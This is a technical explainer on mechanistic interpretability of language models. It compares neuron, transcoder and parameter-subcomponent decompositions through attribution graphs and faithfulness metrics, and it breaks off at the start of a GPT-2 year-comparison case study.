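# Comparing circuits case by case to evaluate interpretability decompositions of language models

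## What is being compared: decompositions and the circuits they yield

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers split a network into parts, work out what each part responds to, and trace how the parts affect one another. A *decomposition* is a way of splitting a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) or its weights (the numbers set by training) into parts that can be studied separately. A *circuit* is the set of parts, and the connections between them, said to produce a given behaviour. A *mechanistic account* is the explanation in words that a researcher draws from a circuit.

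Researchers now have several competing methods for decomposing language models, and these do not always yield the same circuit. One way to judge them is to take a single behaviour, such as completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", recover its circuit with two methods, and compare the results. The conclusions this comparison can support depend on what parts each method divides the model into and how researchers turn those parts into a graph.

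### How a transformer passes information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps one long vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers standing for that token, and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ at position $t$ as two additions:

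$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The first line is attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much position $t$ takes from itself and from each earlier position. It then adds a linear transformation of the weighted sum to the vector at position $t$. The second line is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. The four-layer model trained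 for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) has a residual stream with 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each MLP.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An MLP in layer 10 can respond directly to something that layer 2 added. Circuits in transformers therefore contain long jumps as well as chains of short steps, and two decompositions can differ on which of these carried an effect.

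Neurons are the obvious parts to study, since the model already has them. But many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, so a reader learns little from knowing that one was active. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model with more concepts to represent than dimensions gives them overlapping directions. This works because few concepts are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the smallest case, two properties stored in one dimension. As the properties become rarer, a readout through a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) recovers nearly all the variance of both, while any linear readout loses at least half.

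Polysemanticity alone does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could give every concept its own orthogonal direction, and its neurons would still respond to several concepts if those directions were not aligned with the neuron axes. With or without superposition, the neuron would be the wrong unit. But it is less clear than it once was how poor a unit it is. Braun and colleagues mention work arguing that circuits made of neurons are smaller than researchers had assumed.

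### Five kinds of part

Using neurons as the decomposition requires no further training. If we ignore biases, an MLP computes $\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\, w_i^{\text{out}}$ with $a_i=\sigma(w_i^{\text{in}}\cdot x)$, so each neuron contributes its activation times a fixed output vector. A node in a neuron circuit is one neuron at one token position. It writes to the MLP output of its own layer, and the residual stream carries that contribution onward. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) used neurons as a baseline and made them sparser by setting every activation below a threshold to zero.

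A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns new parts. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and rebuilds it from a few active *features*, the units of a learned decomposition:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

A common SAE training objective is $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_1$, which penalizes reconstruction error and feature activation. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is what it contributes to the reconstruction. An SAE reconstructs the same activations it reads, so its features describe a state of the model but not the computation that produced it. This makes it hard to trace circuits through an MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP that matters for a feature after it on one prompt.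 An attribution computed on that prompt doesn't show whether Polish surnames always have this effect, or whether an English surname would have had it too, because the path between the two features runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

The *per-layer transcoder* (PLT) is their remedy. It has the same form as an SAE, but its training target is the MLP's output where an SAE's target is its own input:

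$$\mathcal{L}=\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda_1\|z(x)\|_1$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z(x)$ its feature activations. A PLT feature reads the residual stream entering one MLP and writes to that MLP's output, replacing the neurons in between. At a single token position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer is $z_i\,(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,i'})$. The activation $z_i$ changes with the prompt, but the dot product is fixed once the transcoders are trained, so a researcher can study the connection in general as well as its size on one input.

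Ameisen and colleagues extended the writing range. In their *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ the residual stream and $y^\ell$ the true MLP output at layer $\ell$:

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),\qquad \hat{y}^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

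JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|\hat{y}^\ell-y^\ell\|^2$ summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty $\lambda\sum_{\ell,i}\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell)$, where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all of a feature's decoder vectors. A PLT is the special case where each feature writes only to its own layer.

*Parameter subcomponents* come from a different starting point. Researchers split the weights themselves and leave the architecture alone. In the notation of *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), each weight matrix becomes

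$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

where every $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind there is, and $\Delta$ is whatever the sum misses. A subcomponent measures how far the matrix's input points along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. It can belong to an attention matrix as easily as to an MLP matrix, whereas the transcoders described above cover MLPs only.

Braun and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, train such a decomposition using a second network, which estimates a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each position. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, doesn't change the model's output. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask drawn from the interval between $g$ and 1, and penalises any change in the model's final predictions. Some masks are random, and an adversary picks others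 to change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep importances low, limit how often each subcomponent is important, and keep $\Delta$ small.

| Part | Training target | Reads | Writes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | none | residual stream entering its MLP | MLP output of its own layer |
| SAE feature | the activation it reads | one chosen place in the model | a reconstruction of that same place |
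| PLT feature | one layer's MLP output | residual stream entering that MLP | MLP output of its own layer |
| CLT feature | the MLP outputs of all layers | residual stream entering one MLP | MLP outputs of its own and all later layers |
| Parameter subcomponent | the model's final output under masking | input of one weight matrix | output of that matrix, in attention or MLP |

All the learned decompositions aim for sparsity, and the standard measure of it is *L0*, the average number of parts active at once. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an L0 of 88 per token. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 30-million-feature CLT had an L0 of 235. Braun and colleagues report 205 active subcomponents per position, out of roughly 10,000 that are ever used. Ranking these figures would be misleading because the models differ in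 size, a CLT feature has a decoder vector for every layer it writes to, and the subcomponent count includes attention. When Braun and colleagues compared their method with transcoders on one model, they counted active parts in three different ways because no single count was fair to both.

### From parts to a graph

A researcher who has transcoders for every layer can build a *replacement model* by swapping the original model's MLPs for these sparse substitutes. In Ameisen and colleagues' evaluation, the best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. Errors in early layers compound in later ones.

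To study one prompt, they therefore build a *local* replacement model. It adds back, as a constant at each layer and position, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoders' reconstruction. It also freezes the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps (which rescale the residual stream before each sublayer) at the values they took when the original model processed that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the original model's output on the prompt. The path from one feature to the next is also linear, so it makes sense to ask how much each feature contributed.

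The nodes of an *attribution graph* are the token embeddings, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error terms. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. These routes run along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. An effect that passes through another feature appears instead as a path of several edges. The weights of a feature's incoming edges, plus any bias, sum to its input before the threshold. An *error node* has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there.

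In an invented example, a prompt contains "Paris" and the model continues with "French". Node A is a feature for Paris with activation 4, node B is a feature for France, and node C is the logit of "French", the raw score from which the model computes that word's probability. The connection strengths are 0.5 from A to B, 1.5 from B to C, and 0.25 from A to C. The edge from A to B is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. B has no other inputs, and 2 exceeds B's threshold, so B has activation 2 and its edge to C is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The direct edge from A to C is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The logit is therefore 3 + 1 = 4, and three quarters of it comes through the France feature. If the original model's logit were 4.5, an error node would supply the missing 0.5 without any explanation of its source.

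Real graphs are far larger, with up to millions of edges even for short prompts, so *pruning* removes the nodes and edges that seem unimportant. The procedure in *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute values of the edge weights, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up the strength of every path from a node to the output. In the invented graph, B gets an influence of 0.75. A gets 1, with 0.25 from its direct edge and 0.75 from the path through B. This total is a better guide to A's role than the direct edge alone. By default, the procedure keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of total influence, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold. But Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and the size of the pruned graph depends heavily on them. One graph for an acronym prompt had 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95 and 55 at the default of 0.8.

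Even 55 nodes are a lot to read, so the researcher groups those that seem to play the same role into a *supernode*. In another acronym prompt, where the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, it only matters that the word begins with D, so the researcher draws the three as one box in the diagram. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of groupings they needed. *Circuit Tracing* leaves readers to judge whether the groups are sensible.

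Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to a feature active on the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Graphs of parameter subcomponents look similar to transcoder graphs but are built differently. Braun and colleagues run the original model instead of a replacement model. To compute each edge, they take the gradient of one subcomponent's activation with respect to another's, block the routes through all other subcomponents, and multiply by the source's activation and causal importance. The gradient compresses the original model's nonlinearities into one number, so these edges are local estimates, whereas a transcoder graph's edges are exact sums within its replacement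 model. Braun and colleagues also warn that nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them.

Either kind of graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by intervening on the original model. *Ablation* switches a part off, fully or partly. *Steering* raises or lowers its activation, sometimes below zero. In the invented case, ablating B should lower the logit from 4 to 1, and steering B to the negative of its usual value should lower it to −2. Ameisen and colleagues often had to steer features to negative values because setting them to zero barely changed the output. They attributed this to their interventions capturing only part of each mechanism.

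### What the scores leave open

Researchers commonly score decompositions by reconstruction error, L0, and ratings of how interpretable the features are, which come from human readers or, increasingly, from another language model. These scores help identify bad decompositions but are much less useful for choosing between two decent ones, as the Paris example shows with one change.

Suppose a CLT describes the same model with one feature, A′, which has an activation of 4 on "Paris". A′ can write to later layers, so it supplies both the early MLP output that came from A and the later one that came from B, and its total edge to "French" is 4 × 1 = 4. The reconstruction is as good as before, L0 improves because one feature is active instead of two, and "Paris" is a clear label. But the circuit no longer includes France, so we can no longer use it to predict that intervening on France would change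 the answer.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) tend to replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy model with a known circuit, which CLTs rewrote in this way while still matching the model's behaviour. Widely used sparsity penalties encouraged the rewriting because intermediate steps require more active features. Anthropic's team saw something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the CLT graph doesn't show this. The PLT graph alone can't establish whether the reinforcement also happens in the original model.

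A more basic weakness of reconstruction is that it is, as Braun and colleagues put it, "necessary (though not sufficient)". They illustrate this with a spurious decomposition that gives every training example its own component, fitted to reproduce the model's output on that example and inactive everywhere else. This decomposition reconstructs the training data perfectly with one active component at a time, but it is a lookup table that one could write down without examining the model's internals.

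Interpretability ratings also separate methods poorly because they assess features one at a time. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, although only the transcoders yielded connections through the MLP that hold across inputs. Shi and colleagues cite a more troubling result, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Methods can also perform similarly in an image model while differing in the connections they provide. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar classification behaviour whether PLTs or CLTs replace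 the MLPs, although only the CLTs attribute effects explicitly across layers.

These cases involve two kinds of success. *Output fidelity* is the degree to which a replacement model, or a circuit cut out of the original, gives the same outputs as the original. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a circuit shows the steps that the original model takes. Testing on unfamiliar inputs makes output fidelity better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness, but not proof. Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the toy-model result, gives the example of two models that both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They give the same outputs on every input, familiar or not, but their circuits differ.

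Interventions come closer to measuring faithfulness. Ameisen and colleagues perturb the local replacement model and the original in the same way and compare the downstream changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. They also caution that, with attention frozen, suppressing a feature is almost bound to affect the features it connects to directly, because the edge is a linear quantity computed from the same weights. It is more informative to test the predicted indirect effects. In the Paris case, the prediction is that suppressing A lowers B *and thereby* most of the logit. Averages over many such tests still provide little evidence about whether the account of a particular behaviour is right.

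Researchers are therefore interested in single cases, where they can compare two circuits side by side and look for the step at which they differ. This comparison also has a weakness, because the graphs have been pruned at a threshold and grouped by hand, and they may differ for that reason alone. It is an open question whether comparing circuits this way shows which decomposition to trust or only that the two disagree.

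## How a comparison is carried out: Anthropic's 2025 test of cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method, and most of the paper concerns cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) alone. Because CLTs take more compute to train than the alternatives, the team also built attribution graphs for the same prompts from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and from neurons, and published many of the CLT and PLT graphs in pairs. The paper therefore shows how a comparison works and where this one was incomplete.

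### From a prompt to a tested account

A comparison starts with a prompt and an output token to explain. The team hand-picked prompts covering factual recall, analogies, arithmetic, French and a little Python. For statistics, they used 260 short excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed continuations too obvious to be interesting.

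The researcher builds one graph per decomposition. Error terms supply whatever the decomposition fails to reconstruct, so a poor decomposition still reproduces the model's answer, but more of that answer comes from error nodes in its graph.

The researcher then prunes both graphs. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes an open-source version of the procedure in which the user sets how much influence to keep, separately for nodes and for edges. Using the same settings for both graphs doesn't make them the same size. If seven PLT features together have the same effect as one CLT feature, the PLT graph needs seven nodes to keep the same influence. A researcher who instead trims both graphs to 50 nodes will discard more of the PLT graph.

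The researcher then labels each surviving feature by looking at the text on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes, and groups features with similar roles into supernodes. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for the name Michael, an early feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, one of which responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The team kept such polysemantic features if they shared something relevant to the prompt.

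The groups allow a mechanistic account. The 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, and the graph shows two main paths to it. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general, including football. Jordan's name activates features about basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

If this account is right, the two paths should be largely independent. The team tested this by steering whole supernodes to the negative of their usual activation. Suppressing either the sport group or the Jordan group strongly affected the "basketball" logit but had much less effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in between also strongly affected the logit.

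The choices made in these tests can affect a comparison of two decompositions. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so researchers must choose which layers to suppress it over. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a confirmation easier to get. A PLT feature writes to only one layer, so suppressing matching features in the two graphs is a different intervention in each. The number of features in a group also affects the result. In the acronym case from the previous section, steering the group that promotes A as the second letter to −1 times its usual value hardly changed the output, partly because that group contained one feature while the group for D contained six. The effect appeared when the group was steered to −5 times its usual value.

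Finally, the researcher repeats these steps with the other decomposition and looks for cases where the two accounts predict different results. Ameisen and colleagues did not take this last step. They interpreted and tested CLT graphs in their case studies, but compared CLTs with PLTs and neurons using statistics and a few pairs of graphs for the reader to inspect.

### Three measures of a graph

Their main statistics reuse the rescaled edge weights from the pruning step. Let $A_{t,s}$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$, ignoring signs. The entries of $A^2$ then give the strength of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

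$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The influence $w_n$ of node $n$ on the output token is the entry of $B$ in the output's row and $n$'s column. If there are several candidate output tokens, $w_n$ is the average of these entries, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

The *replacement score* concerns whole paths. Traced back from the output, every path ends at a token embedding or an error node, and the score is the share of influence that reaches back to the embeddings:

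$$S_{\text{rep}}=\frac{\sum_{e\in\text{embeddings}} w_e}{\sum_{e\in\text{embeddings}} w_e+\sum_{r\in\text{errors}} w_r}$$

The *completeness score* concerns single steps. In the definition that *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) takes over from Anthropic's work, it is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings and not from errors, averaged with the more influential nodes counting for more:

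$$S_{\text{comp}}=\frac{\sum_n w_n\big(1-\sum_{r\in\text{errors}}A_{n,r}\big)}{\sum_n w_n}$$

Here $n$ ranges over the features and the output, which has weight 1. A path that runs through five well-explained features and then ends at an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, but the five features still raise completeness.

*Path length* is the number of edges between an embedding and the output. With $o$ for the output, the share of the embeddings' influence that arrives in at most $\ell$ steps is

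$$P_\ell=\frac{1}{S_{\text{rep}}}\sum_{e\in\text{embeddings}}\big(A+A^2+\cdots+A^\ell\big)_{o,e}$$

and the average length is $\sum_\ell \ell\,(P_\ell-P_{\ell-1})$. Ameisen and colleagues use it as a measure of simplicity, on the grounds that a reader has fewer links to interpret in a shorter chain.

The invented Paris graph from the previous section shows how the measures behave. Suppose the embedding of "Paris" is the only input to the Paris feature, and an error node supplies 0.5 of the total logit of 4.5. The error's share is 0.5 / 4.5, so the replacement score is 0.89. Completeness is 0.96, because only the output has an error among its inputs. Two-thirds of the output's input comes through the France feature by a path of three steps, and two-ninths comes by a path of two, so the average path length is 2.75. If the single cross-layer feature that writes everything itself replaces the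 two features, the replacement score is still 0.89 and completeness falls slightly to 0.94, but the path length drops to 2. The graph scores better on simplicity only because it no longer includes France.

All three measures apply to the graph before pruning. To score a pruned graph, researchers count the removed nodes as error. When the acronym graph in the previous section was pruned from 236 nodes to 55, its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and pruning it further to 27 nodes lowered it to 0.58. Published diagrams are smaller still, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately gave no scores for them, because such diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". The website Neuronpedia, where anyone can build attribution graphs, does score them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives Neuronpedia's definitions,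 which use the same two names but count only the features that someone has grouped. A completeness score from Neuronpedia therefore depends on how much grouping the user has done, so it is not comparable with one from *Circuit Tracing*.

### What the team found

The comparison used the 18-layer model and dictionaries of up to 10 million features in total. When the team replaced the model's MLPs with each type of transcoder, CLTs matched the original model's top prediction more often than PLTs with the same number of features. CLTs also had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity and did better on two interpretability tests scored by a language model. Neurons did clearly worse than either type of transcoder at every activation threshold the team tried.

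For the graphs, the team plotted averages over the 260 excerpts and printed a few values beside links to example pairs. The safest reading is that the printed values describe those examples.

| Measure | Example prompt | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | an analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
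| Replacement score | "Examiner interviews are available via" | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two decompositions have surprisingly different replacement scores, given that their completeness scores are almost equal. Path length may account for most of the difference. If every node on a path gets a share $c$ of its input from something other than errors, then a path of $L$ steps keeps $c^L$ of its influence. This gives $0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$ for the PLT, close to the reported scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough, partly because the lengths come from one prompt and the scores from another. But it suggests that the CLT's higher replacement score is not independent evidence in its favour, because the PLT explains nearly as much at each step but takes more steps.

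The team attributes the extra steps to *amplification*, in which similar features activate one another in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, they all collapse into features at layer 1. Amplification is useful because the residual stream in many transformers grows exponentially from layer to layer, and each sublayer rescales the stream before using it, so information that stays at its original size gradually fades. The model has to keep writing "Copenhagen" to the stream so that later layers can read it. One CLT feature can represent all of this rewriting, while a PLT or a set of neurons needs separate parts in each layer.

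This makes the CLT graph easier to read, because readers don't have to recognise seven features as one. The graph is also easier to trace, because if the PLT lacks a feature for one link of the chain, an error node takes its place and breaks the path back to the input.

The metrics show that CLT graphs have shorter paths and that less of their influence begins in error nodes. They don't show that people understand CLT graphs better, because no one measured how quickly or accurately readers could interpret either kind of graph. Ameisen and colleagues instead invite readers to compare the paired graphs. Readers also have to judge by inspection whether the features in a collapsed chain were duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the metrics as useful for tracking progress and for flagging prompts where the method does badly, not as quantities to optimise for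 their own sake.

### What must be equal

A difference between two graphs can come from the decompositions themselves or from how the decompositions were trained and the graphs pruned. A comparison has to use the same model, prompt and output token, which is easy to arrange, but matching the training and pruning is harder.

Ameisen and colleagues matched dictionary size, comparing 10 million cross-layer transcoder (CLT) features with 10 million per-layer transcoder (PLT) features. But each CLT feature has more parameters because it can have several decoder vectors. The CLT for this model covers 17 layers, so if its features are spread evenly across them, each has nine decoder vectors on average. With the encoder vector, that makes ten vectors per feature, compared with two for a PLT, or about five times the parameters. For equal training compute instead of equal feature counts, the paper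 draws the more modest conclusion that CLTs did better on some metrics and about as well on others.

A dictionary with more active features per token (a higher L0) can usually reconstruct more, so comparing a single pair of dictionaries shows little unless their L0 values are close. It is better to train several of each kind at different L0 values and compare the curves. Training data also matters. A dictionary trained on little French will leave large errors on a French prompt, which a reader may wrongly attribute to the architecture.

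Neurons are the hardest to compare fairly. Without a threshold, they reproduce each MLP's output exactly, so the graph has no error nodes and a perfect replacement score, but it is far too large to read. The team set the threshold roughly where the neurons' automated interpretability scores matched those of the smallest dictionaries. This doesn't control for other properties, and it excludes all the weaker neurons from the explanation. A different rule for choosing neurons could give a different result.

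Even in a well-matched comparison, nodes don't correspond one to one. A single CLT node can stand for seven PLT nodes, as it does for Copenhagen, and its edges sum effects that the PLT graph divides among several layers. Two dictionaries of the same kind can also differ. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs tended to have narrower features. Counting shared nodes would therefore understate the agreement between two graphs that describe the same step at different resolutions.

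Overlap between circuits is an unreliable guide even when their nodes match. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared circuits made of the model's own components, which are the same whichever method selects them, and found that circuits with high overlap were not always equally faithful. Researchers can instead compare which intermediate steps each account contains and what it predicts will happen if a step fails.

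### The replication on open models

Anthropic's 18-layer model is private, so other researchers could not check these results on it. Later in 2025, people from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode pooled their attempts to reproduce the method on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published the results on Neuronpedia in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. The replication is not fully independent, since several of its authors also wrote *Circuit Tracing*, but it used different models and much of the training code was new.

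The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The group trained each dictionary on 100 million tokens and measured replacement scores on 260 curated prompts. They improved on the original design in two ways. They matched dictionaries by parameter count instead of feature count, giving PLTs $2^{17}$ features per layer and CLTs $2^{15}$. They also trained dictionaries at many levels of sparsity to plot the replacement score against L0.

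CLTs still generally performed better than PLTs, at least for graphs with a few hundred active features per token or fewer, the range researchers want. The same was true on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. But the group described PLTs as worse but "not dramatically worse", whereas Ameisen and colleagues had called the move from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders their biggest methodological improvement. The two studies therefore disagree somewhat about the size of the difference, and matching by parameters probably explains part of this disagreement. GPT-2 Small also has fewer layers, which leaves less room for long chains of amplification.

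The replication also found that a decomposition can imitate the model more closely without getting a better replacement score. The group tried *skip transcoders*, which are PLTs with an additional linear map from the MLP's input to its output and no sparsity penalty on that map. On GPT-2 these had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better. The group suspects that the linear map carries errors from earlier layers forward. They also fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, the measure that favours CLTs, got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

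A researcher can get a small graph by training a very sparse dictionary or by training a less sparse one and pruning harder. Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two works best, and they recommend a training L0 about five to ten times the L0 wanted in the final graph. This complicates the advice to hold pruning equal, because two graphs with the same number of nodes may come from different combinations of training sparsity and pruning, one of which suits its dictionary better.

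The group also say they don't know why cross-layer connections help or what they correspond to in the original model. One idea is that part of each MLP acts almost linearly and passes earlier features along, which the cross-layer decoders capture. But skip transcoders should capture this too, and they did worse than CLTs. Both kinds remain in use, and Hanna and colleagues, who support both in their library, say that CLTs give sparser circuits but are harder to train.

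### Shorter is not the same as truer

The replication makes it more likely that CLTs really do score better, but it doesn't address the objection that the scores favour short graphs for being short. A decomposition that drops a real intermediate step will shorten the path, and it may also raise the replacement score because error has fewer places to enter. CLT training rewards dropping such steps, as the Boolean toy model in the previous section showed and as a later case involving a memorised software licence suggests for a real language model.

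Perturbation tests are better evidence here because they depend on what the original model does. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the CLT graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influence values in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs track real effects, but this test covered only CLTs. In the team's broader perturbation test, described in the previous section, PLTs predicted the direction of the change about as well as CLTs. PLTs predicted its size more accurately one layer later, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then built up slightly faster over several layers. Neither method was clearly better on this measure, which is the closest in the paper to mechanistic faithfulness. The large advantage of CLTs is in path length and the scores that depend on it.

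When a chain purely amplifies, with every link repeating the same content, I think collapsing it only does what a careful reader would do by hand, and the explanation in words is the same either way. Someone reading the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt would group the seven Copenhagen features into one supernode, and the resulting diagram would look much like the CLT's.

The chain in that example isn't pure, because the PLT graph also contains the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that is missing from the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model does the same. To test this, a researcher could suppress the Denmark direction in the original model partway through the layers, after the first Copenhagen features have had their effect, and then measure Copenhagen's representation in later layers. That representation should weaken if the PLT account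 is right, but stay about the same if the CLT account is right, because the later Copenhagen signal would then come from layer 1. Either result would be better evidence about which graph to believe on this prompt than the difference between 2.3 and 3.7 steps.

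## Comparing years in GPT-2 Small: neurons, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic compared CLT and PLT graphs without an earlier circuit to check either against, but such a circuit exists for one small behaviour of GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model continues with a two-digit number above 11, so that the war ends after it began. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) explained this behaviour with neurons in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, and Dunefsky and colleagues later studied it with per-layer transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* then used a cross-layer transcoder to test whether the method would recover the mechanism already described.

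### The task and where the model does it

GPT-2 splits a year such as 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32", so the answer is a single token. Hanna and colleagues filled the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX" with 120 nouns that can have a duration, and left out years that GPT-2 stores as one token, such as 1700. They scored the model by its probability difference, which is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest:

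$$\text{PD}=\sum_{y>YY}p_y-\sum_{y\le YY}p_y$$

Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 scored 81.7%, where 100% would mean that all the probability went to later years. The probabilities of later years fall off 15 to 20 years after the start year, presumably because the wars and pilgrimages in the training text seldom lasted longer.

Hanna and colleagues used *path patching* to find the parts responsible. They replaced one component's contribution along one route with the contribution it makes on a second prompt, whose start year ends in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 1, and the score drops. They found that several attention heads copy the start year to the last position, and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for later years. MLP 10 mostly affects the output directly, while MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs. Patching MLP 8's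 direct route reduced performance by 14%, and patching its indirect routes reduced it by 39%.

They then gave the 01 prompts to every part of the model except the circuit's own paths. The score was 72.7%, nearly nine-tenths of the full model's. When they instead gave the 01 prompts only to the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%. This is good evidence that they found the right heads and MLPs, but it doesn't show how an MLP gets from a start year to a set of later years.

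### Reading a year-by-year heatmap

All three groups approached that problem by asking how much each part of an MLP raises or lowers each candidate year. A part with activation $a$ and output vector $w^{\text{out}}$ changes the logit of year $ZZ$, when the start year is $YY$, by roughly

$$H(YY,ZZ)=a(YY)\,\big(w^{\text{out}}\cdot u_{ZZ}\big)$$

where $u_{ZZ}$ is the vector that the model uses to compute that year's logit. The approximation ignores the last normalisation step. Plotting $H$ with start years as rows and predicted years as columns gives a heatmap, usually blue where the part promotes a year and red where it suppresses one.

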